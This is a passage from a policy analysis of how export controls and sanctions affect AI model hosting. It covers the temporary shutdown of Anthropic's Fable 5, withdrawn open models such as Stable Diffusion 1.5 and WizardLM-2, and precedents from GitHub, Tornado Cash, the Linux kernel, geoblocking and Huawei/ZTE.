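Commerce lifted the controls after 18 days. *中国大模型的集体隐形出海* (王智远, 2026), a column on a Chinese news site, reports that Anthropic agreed to cooperate with government reviews of new models and to report security risks on its own initiative. Commerce kept the power to reimpose the controls. The column is not an ideal source for an agreement between two American parties, but the terms are plausible. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) adds that the administration extended its restrictions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

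This kind of bargain works only if the company can switch the model off later. Zhipu could promise to report risks in GLM-5.3, but it couldn't promise to withdraw the model once others had downloaded the weights.

### Is remote access an export?

Anthropic disagreed with the order but complied, so the episode did not settle Khawam's legal question of whether using a hosted model counts as exporting it.

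When someone in Berlin uses Fable 5, the weights stay on a server, and only the model's answer crosses the border. Since 2009 BIS has told companies that selling computing capacity over the internet is a service, which the export rules do not generally cover. On that view, Anthropic needed an export licence only for answers that contained controlled technology.

The government could reply that this misses the purpose of the rules. A foreign intelligence service that can put any question to Mythos 5 gets most of the benefit of owning it without buying the hardware. Some answers might also be controlled in their own right, such as working code for breaking into a particular system. This second argument is stronger legally but supports a much narrower order. It would justify requiring a licence for certain answers, or for customers likely to ask for them, but not easily for a French schoolteacher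 who wants help with a lesson plan.

A US inference provider that serves Meiyu to a user in Jakarta could argue that it sends only answers, as Anthropic does, and that the exclusion for published files applies. A hub could rely only on the exclusion, because it sends the whole model across the border.

### Where Anthropic's customers could go

Commentators quickly concluded that the shutdown would push users worldwide toward Chinese models. Lo (2026), in *US Anthropic ban is best advert for Chinese AI*, argued that cutting off foreigners only drew attention to China's open alternatives. Shen (2026), in *Anthropic's AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine*, reported concern about the reliability of American AI services. Both wrote while Fable 5 was still unavailable.

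On the Monday after the directive, shares in Zhipu's Hong Kong holding company rose by as much as 48 percent, then lost some of that gain, according to Quartz (2026). Zhipu had just said that it would release GLM-5.2 that week with no access restrictions.

Graylin and Rosenwasser list other launches from the same days. Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and the Japanese lab Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser say that all three launches were responses to Washington. That can be true only of the advertising and perhaps the dates. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters, and its weights came out four days after the directive, so Zhipu must have trained it well before anyone in Beijing had heard of the directive.

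There is much less evidence that customers moved. Graylin and Rosenwasser point to the growth of Chinese open models on OpenRouter since late 2024, but most of that growth must have come before June, so it doesn't show the effect of the shutdown. It would be more useful to compare the weeks just before 12 June with the 18 days that followed, and then see whether customers came back in July.

王智远 writes in a column that the coding company Cursor, the legal AI company Harvey and Thomson Reuters moved from closed American models to Chinese open ones. The directive can't have caused Cursor's move, because Cursor released its Chinese-based model, Composer 2, in March, three months before the directive. 王智远 points to a more ordinary motive, that a supplier can raise its prices, change its terms or start competing with its customers. Thomson Reuters' technology chief compared using someone else's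 model to renting a house, and training one's own to buying. The shutdown gave companies that already wanted their own models another reason to train them.

For most Fable 5 customers, the obvious substitute was Anthropic's Opus 4.8, which stayed online throughout. They could switch to it under the same contract by changing the model's name in a line of code. In a test of long office projects reported by Tom's Hardware, Fable 5 scored 1,587, Opus 4.8 scored 1,356 and GLM-5.2 scored 1,266. If these scores work like ordinary Elo ratings, which predict how often one competitor beats another, Fable 5 would beat GLM-5.2 about 86 percent of the time and Opus 4.8 would beat GLM-5.2 about 63 percent of the time. Some customers surely tried GLM-5.2 that week, but a mass departure would be surprising when a higher-scoring model was already available on their accounts.

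Switching to GLM would not necessarily have protected them from Washington either. A German company that left Fable 5 for GLM-5.2 on Cloudflare would still depend on an American company that Commerce could write to. It would be safer in that many other providers, including some outside the United States, had the same weights. To be fully protected, it would have to download the model and run it on its own machines. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that the US defence contractor Palantir recommended something close to this when it urged customers to use open weights to "control their fate".

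The longer-term effect was probably on how companies plan. Baker McKenzie, another law firm, told multinational companies to start preparing for the models in their workflows to become unavailable. A company that follows this advice might keep a tested copy of an open model in reserve. If the best open model for the job is Chinese, a US order about an American model would have led to more private copies of Chinese models, and private copies are the hardest to reach with a later ban.

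This evidence comes from a single case involving one operator and two closed models, made by an American company that was eager to stay on good terms with its government. The case shows how quickly a company will act on a direct order and how far the effects can spread beyond the people named in the order. It is no guide to how mirrors, re-uploaders or foreign hubs would respond, because none of them had the model files.

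### Open models that their owners deleted

Owners have withdrawn open models from Hugging Face several times, and these cases involve copies. The best-documented case is Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that the New York company Runway published in October 2022.

Soon after the model's release, Stability AI, which had paid for the computing, asked Hugging Face to take down Runway's page for it. In the public thread *Report : Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face replied that it did not know what agreements the two companies had. It flagged the page as having disputed intellectual property rights and said it was waiting for a formal legal request. It reserved the right to disable the page later and asked both companies to explain their positions, preferably in public. The page stayed up for almost two more years.

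In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory found links to sexual images of children in LAION's index of online pictures, which was used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. LAION took the index offline at once and published a cleaned version eight months later. Nobody could clean Stable Diffusion in the same way, and researchers pressed for its withdrawal. One of them, David Evan Harris, wrote to ask Runway why the model was still available. Runway deleted the model's page days later, on 29 August 2024, and called this a "planned deprecation of research models and code", according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

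The model was back on Hugging Face within nine days. A community account with one member, listed as Hugging Face's *SD v1.5*, had a related model for filling in parts of a picture by 6 September and a full copy of the original by 7 September. The main copy's download counter later reached 2.36 million. Other users also made copies, including Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, which is openly labelled as a mirror of Runway's old page.

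Outside the hub, the model remained available without interruption after the deletion. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) names Civitai, a site for sharing image models, as another popular platform that hosted it. The US inference provider DeepInfra still offered the model in 2025, with a description that referred people to Runway's code.

Software that looked for the model under its old name broke. A user called muhammad-mujtaba-ai posted a warning on the page of another model that depended on it, saying that the original was gone and telling others to use a different copy. As late as 2025, aki0327 asked for help on Hugging Face's forum because a training tool could not download the model. This user thought the problem was an unsigned licence agreement and asked the staff to reset it. Someone explained that the page no longer existed and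 gave the name of the replacement. The repair took one changed line, but the hub's error message had not helped the user work out what was wrong.

Microsoft's withdrawal of WizardLM-2 was faster and even less effective. A team at the company released the language model on 15 April 2024 and took it down about a day later, saying it had forgotten to test for toxicity, or how readily the model produces offensive text. By then people had downloaded the model, and its Apache 2.0 licence let them redistribute it. Copies reappeared on Hugging Face almost immediately, and inference providers then sold access to the largest version for months.

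The team had announced three sizes of WizardLM-2 but uploaded the weights of only two, and never released the third, which had 70 billion parameters. Within a day, people had saved copies of the two uploaded models, but they had no way to get the third. Similarly, if Beijing refused to let Meiyu 2 leave the country, people abroad would still have Meiyu but could not get its successor.

Less popular models fare worse when they are withdrawn. In 2025, Stability AI's pages for Stable Diffusion 2 and 2.1 began returning errors, apparently without notice. One person found out while trying to reproduce a research paper, and another was in the middle of a project. Neither could tell whether the company had deleted the models or made them private. A volunteer found four copies, about 101 GB in all, under personal accounts and advised people to save them quickly.

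These copies were also harder to trust, because the original files' hashes are usually found on the original page. Once that page is gone, a downloader needs hashes that someone recorded beforehand. Many people will have recorded them for a famous model, but a researcher who wants an old model with four surviving copies may have to take a stranger's word that nobody has altered the files.

A government ban would differ greatly from these withdrawals by owners, which left everyone else free to host the models. After Runway deleted its files, others could still lawfully share them, and Hugging Face let the copies stay. If Commerce prohibited Meiyu and its derivatives, hosting the community copy on a US hub would be as unlawful as hosting the Beijing lab's own page. The cases do show that enough people keep copies of a popular model to restore it within days, but after a ban they would have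 to host those copies outside US hubs.

### Why the hosts reacted differently

Hugging Face left GLM up, Anthropic shut down its best models in an evening, and nobody tried to remove the copies of Stable Diffusion. The hosts responded differently mainly because they had received different instructions.

Hosting GLM carried almost no legal risk, and the models brought in money. Cloudflare charges $2,280 for a billion input tokens and 200 million output tokens on GLM-5.3. Anthropic would almost certainly have been penalised if it had ignored a letter that named the company and both models. The people who re-uploaded Stable Diffusion and WizardLM-2 had licences that allowed it, and no one had ordered the hosts to remove anything.

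Officials' views of the models' danger seem to have mattered much less. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) judged Zhipu's newest GLM model to be the most capable at cyberattacks of any open-weight model so far. An American developer found that it could build complete attacks on its own, about as well as a model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The Commerce Department, which includes NIST, forced Fable 5 offline over a reported jailbreak but left GLM on Hugging Face despite NIST's test results. One likely reason is that an order could stop people from using Fable 5 but not GLM.

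Hugging Face followed the same pattern in 2022. Stability AI had a serious claim when it asked for a removal, but the hub waited for a formal request. Hosts have generally acted on instructions addressed to them and kept models up despite complaints, threats and bad publicity. If that holds, a listing of DeepSeek would probably lead US hubs to remove very little, while an order naming the hub and the model would lead it to remove a great deal within hours. The cases are less useful for predicting how a host would respond to a vague order that names a lab and mentions "derivatives" without defining them. The host could not safely ignore such an order, but would not know exactly what to remove.

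One company's decision also has less effect when several companies host a model. Fable 5 became unavailable when Anthropic turned it off. If AWS dropped GLM 5.3, however, its customers could move to Cloudflare the same day, so AWS would lose business without making the model harder to get. This discourages hosts from removing more than they must. A private letter to one company, which worked with Anthropic, would do little to restrict an open model. Commerce would have to write to every US host at once or issue a public rule, and either would give people time to download the weights.

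## What happened when code platforms applied sanctions

Hosts of ordinary software have applied blocking sanctions and country embargoes since 2019, sometimes under rules as vague as the ones a model hub's lawyers would fear. No host of open models has yet had to apply either to its models. Most of the software cases involve GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where developers store code and work on it together. GitHub keeps each project and its full history in a folder called a repository, which the owner can make public or private.

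### GitHub and the embargoed countries

In July 2019 GitHub began notifying users in Crimea, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria that it had restricted their accounts. One of them was Anatoliy Kashkin, a Crimean resident who wrote GameHub, a free program for organising computer games. He warned users that he might not be able to keep maintaining it, according to AlternativeTo's *GitHub is starting to block developers in countries with US trade sanctions*.

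GamesIndustry.biz's *US trade sanctions force GitHub to restrict access* reports that GitHub locked private repositories and paid accounts but left public repositories alone. Nat Friedman, then chief executive, said the company had tried to "do no more than what is required by the law". Silicon Republic's *GitHub has blocked developers from Iran, Syria and Crimea* (2019) quotes his apologetic remark that the effects on developers were painful to hear about.

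GitHub largely kept to that with files, but it made more mistakes with people. It ignores nationality and infers users' locations from signals such as internet addresses and payment history. An Iranian living in Berlin was therefore supposed to keep access, while a German on holiday in Tehran could lose it until they left Iran. In early 2020 GitHub briefly locked Aurelia, a web programming project led by an American, and then apologised. In January 2021 a company complained that GitHub had blocked its whole account because one employee had opened a laptop while visiting family in Iran. GitHub describes such errors as rare and lets users appeal, but requires them to supply the proof.

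Owners of locked private repositories could not download or delete their own files because GitHub read the law as forbidding both. Those with free accounts could regain access by making the repository permanently public, so the embargo gave some of them a reason to publish their private code.

A Chinese AI lab under blocking sanctions would be worse off than Kashkin. GitHub kept public repositories open in places like Crimea for personal communications but not for business. But it shuts out blocked parties entirely, wherever they are. A model hub with the same policy would close the lab's account, and the lab would lose access to any unreleased files stored there.

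GitHub restored service to its Iranian users by getting a licence from the US Treasury. GitHub's *Advancing developer freedom* (2021) announced on 5 January that the licence covered every service, "private and public, free and paid". The company had spent two years making its case, according to Telangana Today's *GitHub to operate in Iran after green signal from US* (2021). GitHub has since restored full service in Syria, after the US relaxed its sanctions on the country. Its services are generally available in Cuba but still restricted in Crimea.

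The licence covered only GitHub. The Center for Human Rights in Iran's *U.S. Government, Companies Can Do More to Promote Internet Freedom in Iran* (2021) said that Iranians still had to rely largely on domestic tools that the state could monitor, which was especially dangerous for dissidents. In September 2022 the Treasury issued a broader general licence, which GitHub welcomed because it would let other platforms offer Iranians the same access. If the Treasury licensed Hugging Face to keep distributing Meiyu, a smaller hub would need its own licence or a general one.

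A new open model attracts interest for about six weeks, so a licence for Meiyu that took two years to win this way would come after most people had moved on.

### Deleting more than the account

In 2019, Chinese developers worried that they would be the next to lose access. GitHub told a reporter that they would not lose access to open source code, according to Borak's *GitHub says Chinese developers are safe from export restrictions*. In April 2022, GitHub suspended some Russian developers' accounts, which it linked to companies under US sanctions.

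*GitHub suspending Russian accounts* (Squires, 2022), written by a maintainer of some open source testing tools, describes how the suspensions affected other people's projects. A suspended contributor's proposed changes, bug reports and comments disappeared from those projects without any warning to the maintainers. The projects kept the code they had already accepted but lost much of the discussion explaining it.

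GitHub restored everything within two days of the complaint. According to *GitHub supprime les issues et pull requests de comptes russes suspendus*, GitHub explained that it had only one mechanism for removing an account's activity, which it had built for spammers. Erasing all trace of a spammer is sensible, but Squires thought GitHub should have frozen the Russian accounts and left their past work in place.

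A model hub could easily make the same mistake. The Beijing lab's account contains Meiyu's weights, but probably also answers to users' questions, corrections to other people's models, and small code files that derivative models depend on. A lawyer who tells the hub to "close the account" may not know that doing so deletes all of this.

Other companies read the Russian sanctions more strictly than GitHub did. *In War and Peace* (2022) describes how the database company MongoDB decided that an online subscription counted as a sale and stopped offering its service in Russia. *Digital Discrimination of Users in Sanctioned States* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2024) reports that Amazon Web Services and Slack withdrew support so abruptly that the Treasury had to clarify that it wanted information to keep flowing.

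### Tornado Cash

A closer parallel to banning a model came in August 2022, when the Treasury put blocking sanctions on Tornado Cash, open source software that hides where cryptocurrency came from.

It works on Ethereum, a payment network that records every transfer in a public ledger. A user pays a fixed amount, such as 1 or 10 units of the currency, into a pool with many other people's identical deposits. Later the user withdraws the same amount to a new address, using a cryptographic proof that shows they made one of the deposits but not which one. Anyone can see the deposits and withdrawals in the ledger but can't match them.

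The pools run on smart contracts, which are programs stored on the ledger. In 2020 the developers gave up their power to change the main ones, so nobody could edit or delete them, much like Meiyu's weights on a stranger's disk. The Treasury said criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through the service, including money stolen by North Korean hackers. It sanctioned Tornado Cash along with 45 Ethereum addresses, according to Blockworks' *Is Ethereum Censorship a Concern Post-Merge?*.

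The same day, GitHub removed the project's code and suspended the accounts of three of the project's developers. The Treasury had not listed any of the three as individuals, nor had it said whether Americans could read or copy the code. GitHub therefore went further than the sanctions required, at least in suspending the developers, though its lawyers had only hours to interpret the first US sanctions of this kind. GitHub's own policy barred blocked parties but did not specify whether a program could count as one.

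Later that month, Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University who used the code in his teaching, put a copy back on GitHub. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, represented him, and GitHub left his copy up. On 13 September the Treasury clarified that Americans could copy, publish, discuss and teach with the code, but still could not use Tornado Cash to make a transfer. GitHub then restored the original repositories, at first as read-only.

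The clarification took 36 days, which is quick for a sanctions office, but its distinction between reading Tornado Cash's code and sending money through it would be hard to apply to Meiyu. Someone can read the code without helping a launderer, but people download model weights mainly to run them. A safety researcher could claim to be studying Meiyu, as Green was studying the code, but the US retailer could not.

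Six users of Tornado Cash sued the Treasury, with funding from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. In November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for them in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. IEEPA lets the government block property in which a foreigner has an interest. The judges held that the unchangeable contracts were not property, because nobody could own or control them or stop others from using them. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its list in March 2025.

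Meiyu's defenders could similarly argue that a saved copy may no longer be the lab's property, because the lab can't stop anyone from running it. But the lab may own a copyright in the weights and offers them under a licence, whereas nobody had similar rights in the contracts. A hub can also delete the files on its own servers, and the court would probably consider that important. The ruling binds courts only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. It didn't depend on the exemption for informational materials, so a host could raise both arguments.

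The users took more than two years to win in court, and their victory did little for the developers, who faced separate criminal cases. A Dutch court convicted one developer, Alexey Pertsev, of money laundering in May 2024, and an American jury convicted another, Roman Storm, of one of three charges in August 2025. Anyone deciding whether to re-upload a banned model would notice these convictions at least as much as the users' victory.

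### How many intermediaries went along

Ethereum's ledger is public, so researchers could count how many companies excluded Tornado Cash. Nobody has been able to do this for any other kind of host.

Companies that connect apps to Ethereum acted first. Alchemy and Infura refused to serve users who tried to bring in money from addresses linked to Tornado Cash, according to The Block's *At least 23% of Ethereum blocks are complying with US sanctions*. The network itself adds transactions to the ledger in batches called blocks, about one every 12 seconds. Since September 2022, it has chosen an operator called a validator to propose each block. Most validators get their blocks from specialist firms called builders, through go-betweens called relays. Validators, builders and relays can each keep a transaction out of a block, and a relay that followed the sanctions would refuse blocks containing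 payments to or from Tornado Cash.

Estimates of how many did so differ mainly because they count different blocks at different times. *Blockchain Censorship* (2024) is the later, published version of the 2023 study by Wahrstätter and colleagues.

| Source | Blocks counted | Share from companies or relays applying the sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| The Block, early report | All blocks, soon after the September 2022 change | At least 23% |
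| Wahrstätter and colleagues | All blocks over two months | At least 46% |
| *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* (2023) | Only blocks that came through relays, at the start | Over 80% |
| The Block's *Ethereum's OFAC-compliant blocks fall to 27%* | Daily share, November 2022 and later | 80%, falling to 27% |

OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, had sent no orders to validators or relays and had not said whether adding someone else's transaction to a block broke the law. Careful lawyers disagreed about that, so not all of this was clearly over-compliance. But it is good evidence that under a vague rule, the operators of about half of the infrastructure, and briefly more, will choose the safe reading without being asked.

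Tornado Cash's users could still make transfers, because they needed only one willing validator. If a share *c* of blocks excludes a transaction, and each block is independent of the last, the average number of blocks it has to wait for is

1 / (1 − *c*)

With *c* at 46 percent, this gives an average wait of 1.85 blocks, 85 percent longer than for a transaction that gets into the next block. That matches the average delay in *Blockchain Censorship*. *SoK* (2022), a survey of the field, separately measured median waits of 14.93 seconds for sanctioned transactions and 8.87 seconds for others. Even if 99 percent of blocks had excluded sanctioned transactions, their average wait would have been only about 20 minutes.

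The relays were not very thorough either. *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* found that every relay that promised to follow the sanctions let some forbidden transactions through. One reason, according to *SoK*, is that Flashbots, the best-known relay, went on accepting transactions with newly sanctioned addresses after the Treasury added them to its list on 8 November 2022. A hub that blocked Meiyu's derivatives by checking names against a list would likewise miss each new derivative until someone added its name.

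The share of blocks excluding Tornado Cash transactions fell as validators moved to relays that didn't filter. By the time that share reached 27 percent, over 60 percent of validators were using non-filtering relays such as Ultra Sound, according to The Block. No US agency appears to have punished any of these validators, which must have made switching look safer. Over-compliance by model hosts might decline in the same way if the first hosts to keep a disputed model online went unpunished.

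People used Tornado Cash much less after the sanctions, even though its contracts kept running. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (2025) tracked weekly deposits and withdrawals on three networks from January 2020 to June 2025 and found the earliest and sharpest fall on Ethereum, where the service was largest. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, also found an immediate and lasting drop in use.

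These numbers probably overstate the effect of banning a model. A mixing service hides each user's transfers among everyone else's, so it becomes less useful as people leave, while Meiyu would answer questions just as well with only one user. Exchanges could also see Tornado Cash transfers on a public ledger and freeze users' money, but nobody can see what a person runs on a home computer.

Blender is a better comparison for a model offered only through an API. It was a Bitcoin mixer run by a central operator, and the Treasury had sanctioned it three months earlier. According to Wahrstätter and colleagues, the sanctions stopped its service altogether.

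### The Linux maintainers

Sanctions can also exclude people from working on code without restricting the code itself. This happened in October 2024 with the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. Volunteers and company employees around the world write the kernel, and a file called MAINTAINERS lists who reviews changes to each part of it.

On 18 October Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the project's most senior developers, deleted about a dozen people from the file, nearly all with Russian email addresses. In his note he cited only "various compliance requirements" and said that the people could return if they supplied sufficient documentation. He didn't say which requirements he meant or what documentation would be enough. When other developers objected, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, refused to reverse the change and dismissed many of the complaints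 as the work of Russian trolls.

Within a week, another senior developer, James Bottomley, gave a clearer explanation. Lawyers had advised that people could not be maintainers if they worked for a company on the US sanctions list or one controlled by a listed company. The rule depended on a maintainer's employer, not nationality. But the project had announced it by deleting names, so for several days every Russian contributor had reason to wonder whether they would be removed next. One removed maintainer, Serge Semin, wrote a long farewell to the community. The Russian government said it would set up its own Linux community.

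After the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, the Linux Foundation, which supports the project, had said that the listing didn't affect published software because such software fell outside the export rules (Linux Foundation, 2019). That was right, and it is consistent with what happened in 2024, because blocking sanctions also forbid services, and reviewing someone's work or giving them a position of responsibility might count as a service.

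The kernel kept all the code that the removed maintainers had written. For a model host, the equivalent would be to leave Meiyu online but stop working with the lab. Suppose the lab's engineers notice that Meiyu gives garbled answers on a certain chip and send an inference provider a ten-line fix. Under blocking sanctions, the provider's lawyers might tell it not to reply. The model would stay available but slowly get worse to use, and takedown counts would not show the decline.

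The Linux project could replace a lost maintainer with anyone who could read the code. No one outside the Beijing lab has Meiyu's training data or full training records, so outsiders can fine-tune the model but can't really take over its development.

### Websites that block whole countries

There are few cases like these. The best larger sample of over-compliance comes from geoblocking, in which websites refuse visitors from particular countries.

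In *403 Forbidden* (2018), McDonald, Bernhard and colleagues tested 8,003 popular websites through home internet connections in 177 countries, looking for pages saying that the site was unavailable there. They found three blocked sites in the median country, but 71 in Syria, 67 in Iran and 66 each in Cuba and Sudan. All four countries were under US sanctions at the time. China and Nigeria came next, with 11 each.

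Most of the difference came from one company. Google App Engine, a service for running websites, refused all visitors from the embargoed countries because of how Google read US regulations. It hosted 44 of the 66 sites blocked in Cuba. McDonald and colleagues found blocking in at least one country on 40.7 percent of the App Engine sites in their sample, compared with 3.1 percent of the sites on Cloudflare, which let each customer decide whether to block.

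A model hub is more like App Engine than Cloudflare, because it would apply its reading of an order to all its users' pages at once. If each uploader had to decide whether a Meiyu derivative was lawful, most would probably do nothing, but a single decision by the hub's lawyers would cover thousands of pages.

Cloudflare gave the researchers its own records, which suggest that a company's size also affects whether it blocks a country. Of its large business customers, 16.5 percent blocked North Korea, compared with 0.10 percent of those on the free plan. Hardly anyone in North Korea can reach the internet, so a site gains little from blocking it except lower legal risk. Free customers blocked Russia and China about twice as often as North Korea, more likely because of spam and hacking than legal concerns. The comparison is a little unfair to free customers, who had been able to block countries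 for only about three months, through a software error at Cloudflare.

Ablove and colleagues tested 10,093 sites from a connection in Cuba and found that 546 of them, or 5.4 percent, blocked it, compared with 0.8 percent in the earlier study. Much of the increase must come from better detection, since the new study also detected sites that never answered, while the earlier one detected only sites that returned a recognisable refusal page. Of the 546 sites, 88 percent gave the visitor no useful explanation.

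US rules expressly allow many free online services in Cuba. Yet 44 percent of the blocked sites in categories that Washington encourages, such as technology and education, had a free version and blocked that too. The researchers found no case in which US authorities had punished a company for offering a free online service in Cuba. In the terms used earlier, a very small *p* was enough to make these companies block Cuban visitors, because non-paying visitors from Cuba are worth almost nothing to them.

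GitLab and GitHub are similar code hosts subject to the same US law, but they have treated Cuba differently. Ablove and colleagues found that gitlab.com blocked Cuba, while GitHub generally serves Cubans on both free and paid plans. Two model hubs could easily respond to the same order in different ways, and developers in Havana or Jakarta would then have to rely on the hub whose lawyers accepted more legal risk.

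Neither study can show why any particular site blocks a country. Only about 30 percent of the sites blocking Cuba mentioned sanctions or embargoes in their published terms. Others may have had licensing problems, or no interest in customers whose cards they couldn't charge. The Cuban results also come from a single connection. The reasons are even harder to determine for Russia. Lantern, which makes a tool for getting round internet blocks, summarises a study that found 286 of the 10,000 most popular sites blocking every Russian test connection in May 2022. The measurements can't show whether the sites' owners were obeying sanctions, protesting against the war or defending themselves from cyberattacks.

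### Developers who stopped, returned or left

Research on how developers respond to restrictions has similar trouble separating causes. *The Impact of Sanctions on GitHub Developers and Activities* (Fan, Hovhannisyan and colleagues, 2024) is the closest study, and it covers the yearly activity of 156,493 GitHub users in eight places. Iran, Crimea, Cuba and Syria were under restrictions, and Russia, Greece, Kenya and Hong Kong served as comparisons.

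Of 5,743 Iranian developers who had joined before the restrictions, 34 percent stopped contributing while they were in force. Almost 96 percent of those came back after the Treasury licence. This return rate is weak evidence that such damage is temporary, because the sample excluded everyone with no contributions in 2022, which largely guaranteed a high figure. Iranians who left GitHub for good in 2019 were therefore never counted, so the 34 percent is probably too low as well.

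The comparison with other countries shows no clear effect either. Average growth in Iranian users' activity rose from 152 percent in 2019 to 260 percent in 2020. In Greece it rose from 190 to 349 percent, and in Hong Kong from 216 to 377 percent. The pandemic kept people at home everywhere. The averages are also very unstable, because someone who goes from 2 contributions to 40 counts as growing by 1,900 percent. According to the study, activity in Crimea, Cuba and Syria declined at the start of the sanctions, but its table shows activity still growing, but more slowly. The Crimean sample also has only 200 people.

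Many Iranians may not have needed to get round the restrictions, although Fan and colleagues wonder how so many did. GitHub never closed public repositories in Iran, so a student who worked only on open source projects could have carried on and barely noticed. The restrictions took away private and paid work, which a yearly count of contributions records poorly.

The Russian case involved a larger shock and a better-documented sample. *Digital Traces of Brain Drain* (Wachs, 2022) started from a census of very active developers made in February 2021, a year before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and checked their GitHub profiles again in June and November 2022. By November, 11.1 percent of the 15,543 developers in Russia listed a new country, compared with 2.8 percent of those in ten other countries in the region. The gap of 8.3 percentage points equals about 1,300 people.

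The developers who left had been more active than those who stayed, averaging 418 code contributions over two years compared with 301. They were also more likely to have worked with developers abroad (43 percent, compared with 24 percent of those who stayed). Georgia's small population of active developers nearly doubled. If a government's measures did push AI researchers out of a country, the researchers other labs most wanted would probably leave first.

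Another 13.2 percent of the Russian developers removed their location or replaced it with something meaningless, such as "the moon". Wachs can't tell which of them had moved. Some who listed a new country may also have stayed in Russia, since a freelancer in Moscow had good commercial reasons to claim to be elsewhere.

The study's design cannot separate the effect of sanctions from the effects of the war itself, fear of conscription or disgust with the government. The timing narrows the causes only slightly. The share of Russians listing a new country rose by 3.7 points between June and November, a period that included Russia's September call-up of reservists. But the share rose by 4.6 points in Belarus, which had no call-up, so conscription can't be the only cause. Sanctions may not explain the rest, because Belarus had its own political repression as well as its own sanctions. A US order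 against Meiyu would come with none of the other pressures, so these migration figures don't predict what Chinese AI developers would do.

Most research on US-China tension concerns science rather than code. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) compares groups more and less exposed to the tension, before and after it rose. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese students became 16 percent less likely to start a doctorate in the United States. Scientists in China also began citing American work less, while Americans cited Chinese work as much as before. The method removes trends that affected both groups equally, but it can't separate the effect of export controls from the effects of visa rules, investigations of Chinese-born scientists or hostility.

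### Why weights are harder to rescue than code

Green could repost Tornado Cash's code from a free account in a few minutes because the whole project was small. Meiyu's weights take up about 131 GB, and GitHub rejects ordinary files over 100 MB, so he would have had to split the model into more than 1,300 pieces to post it there.

Sending the weights to people costs far more than storing them. At invented but realistic prices of 2 cents per GB a month for storage and 5 cents per GB for traffic, keeping a copy of Meiyu costs $2.62 a month, and each full download costs $6.55. At 20,000 downloads a month, traffic would cost $131,000. The hobbyist's compressed version would cost about a quarter as much. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would take up about 1.4 TB even at 4 bits per parameter, so each download would cost $70.

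A professor protesting a ban is unlikely to pay for the bandwidth to distribute a large model. BitTorrent spreads that bandwidth among downloaders, and a foreign hub might pay for it to attract users. So companies, governments or volunteers pooling their connections would probably be the ones to keep a banned model available, whereas almost any programmer can do this for code. Small models are an exception, since one with 1 billion parameters fits in about 2 GB, and they make up most of the hub's downloads.

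GitHub's restrictions also worked through accounts. Developers have to log in to contribute code, and GitHub can attach a location to each login. A model hub has no such record for most downloaders. To keep Meiyu from Iranians, it would have to rely on internet addresses or start requiring accounts. Requiring accounts would affect every user, including Americans whom no rule was meant to restrict.

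To apply sanctions, GitHub had to determine where its users were. An order against Chinese models would require the hub to determine where a file came from, so even a perfect record of users' locations would not help much. The location of the German hobbyist's account, for example, would indicate the wrong country.

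## What happened to Huawei, ZTE, Kaspersky and TikTok

GitHub mostly had to decide which people could log in, but between 2018 and 2025 the US government also acted against four large companies and their products. It cut the Chinese equipment makers ZTE and Huawei off from American suppliers, and shut the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky and the Chinese-owned video app TikTok out of the American market. A ban on Meiyu would be closer to the Kaspersky and TikTok measures, since it would keep a foreign product away from American users. But officials more often talk about the Entity List, which they used against Huawei, and the House committees that investigated Chinese models this year compare them to Huawei's equipment.

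### ZTE's three months without American parts

ZTE had illegally sold American equipment to Iran and North Korea. In March 2017 it agreed to plead guilty and accept $1.19 billion in penalties, $300 million of it suspended. BIS also imposed a seven-year denial order but suspended it unless ZTE broke the agreement. A denial order bars a company from any deal involving US-controlled items and bars everyone else from supplying it with them. It is harsher than an Entity List entry, which lets suppliers apply for licences.

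BIS activated the order on 15 April 2018. ZTE had told officials that it had disciplined the employees responsible, but it had paid them full bonuses. Its phones depended on Qualcomm's chips and Google's software, and its network equipment also needed American parts. On 9 May, 24 days later, ZTE, which had about 75,000 employees, announced that its main operations had ceased.

President Trump then said publicly that he wanted ZTE back in business. In June ZTE agreed to pay another $1 billion, put $400 million in escrow, replace its board and senior managers, and accept for ten years a compliance team chosen by BIS. BIS lifted the order on 13 July, after 89 days.

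The order was so broad and clear that suppliers did not need to guess what it meant. A similar order against the Beijing lab would badly damage the lab, which might never get the chips to train Meiyu 2. People already running Meiyu wouldn't notice, because they don't depend on the lab's American suppliers.

### Huawei's suppliers

BIS put Huawei and 68 of its affiliates on the Entity List on 16 May 2019, and many of Huawei's suppliers stopped shipping to the company within days.

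Some suppliers cut off more sales to Huawei than the rules required. Micron, an American maker of memory chips, halted its shipments, then resumed some in June after concluding that the export rules didn't cover certain products. The rules usually don't cover a foreign-made product if controlled American content makes up 25 percent or less of its value. Arm, the British company whose designs are the basis of most phone processors, told its staff in May to stop working with Huawei because Arm's designs contained American technology. In October it decided that its main designs counted as British and that it could keep supplying them. Both companies had good lawyers and a large customer to lose, but they still took weeks or months to find out what they were allowed to sell.

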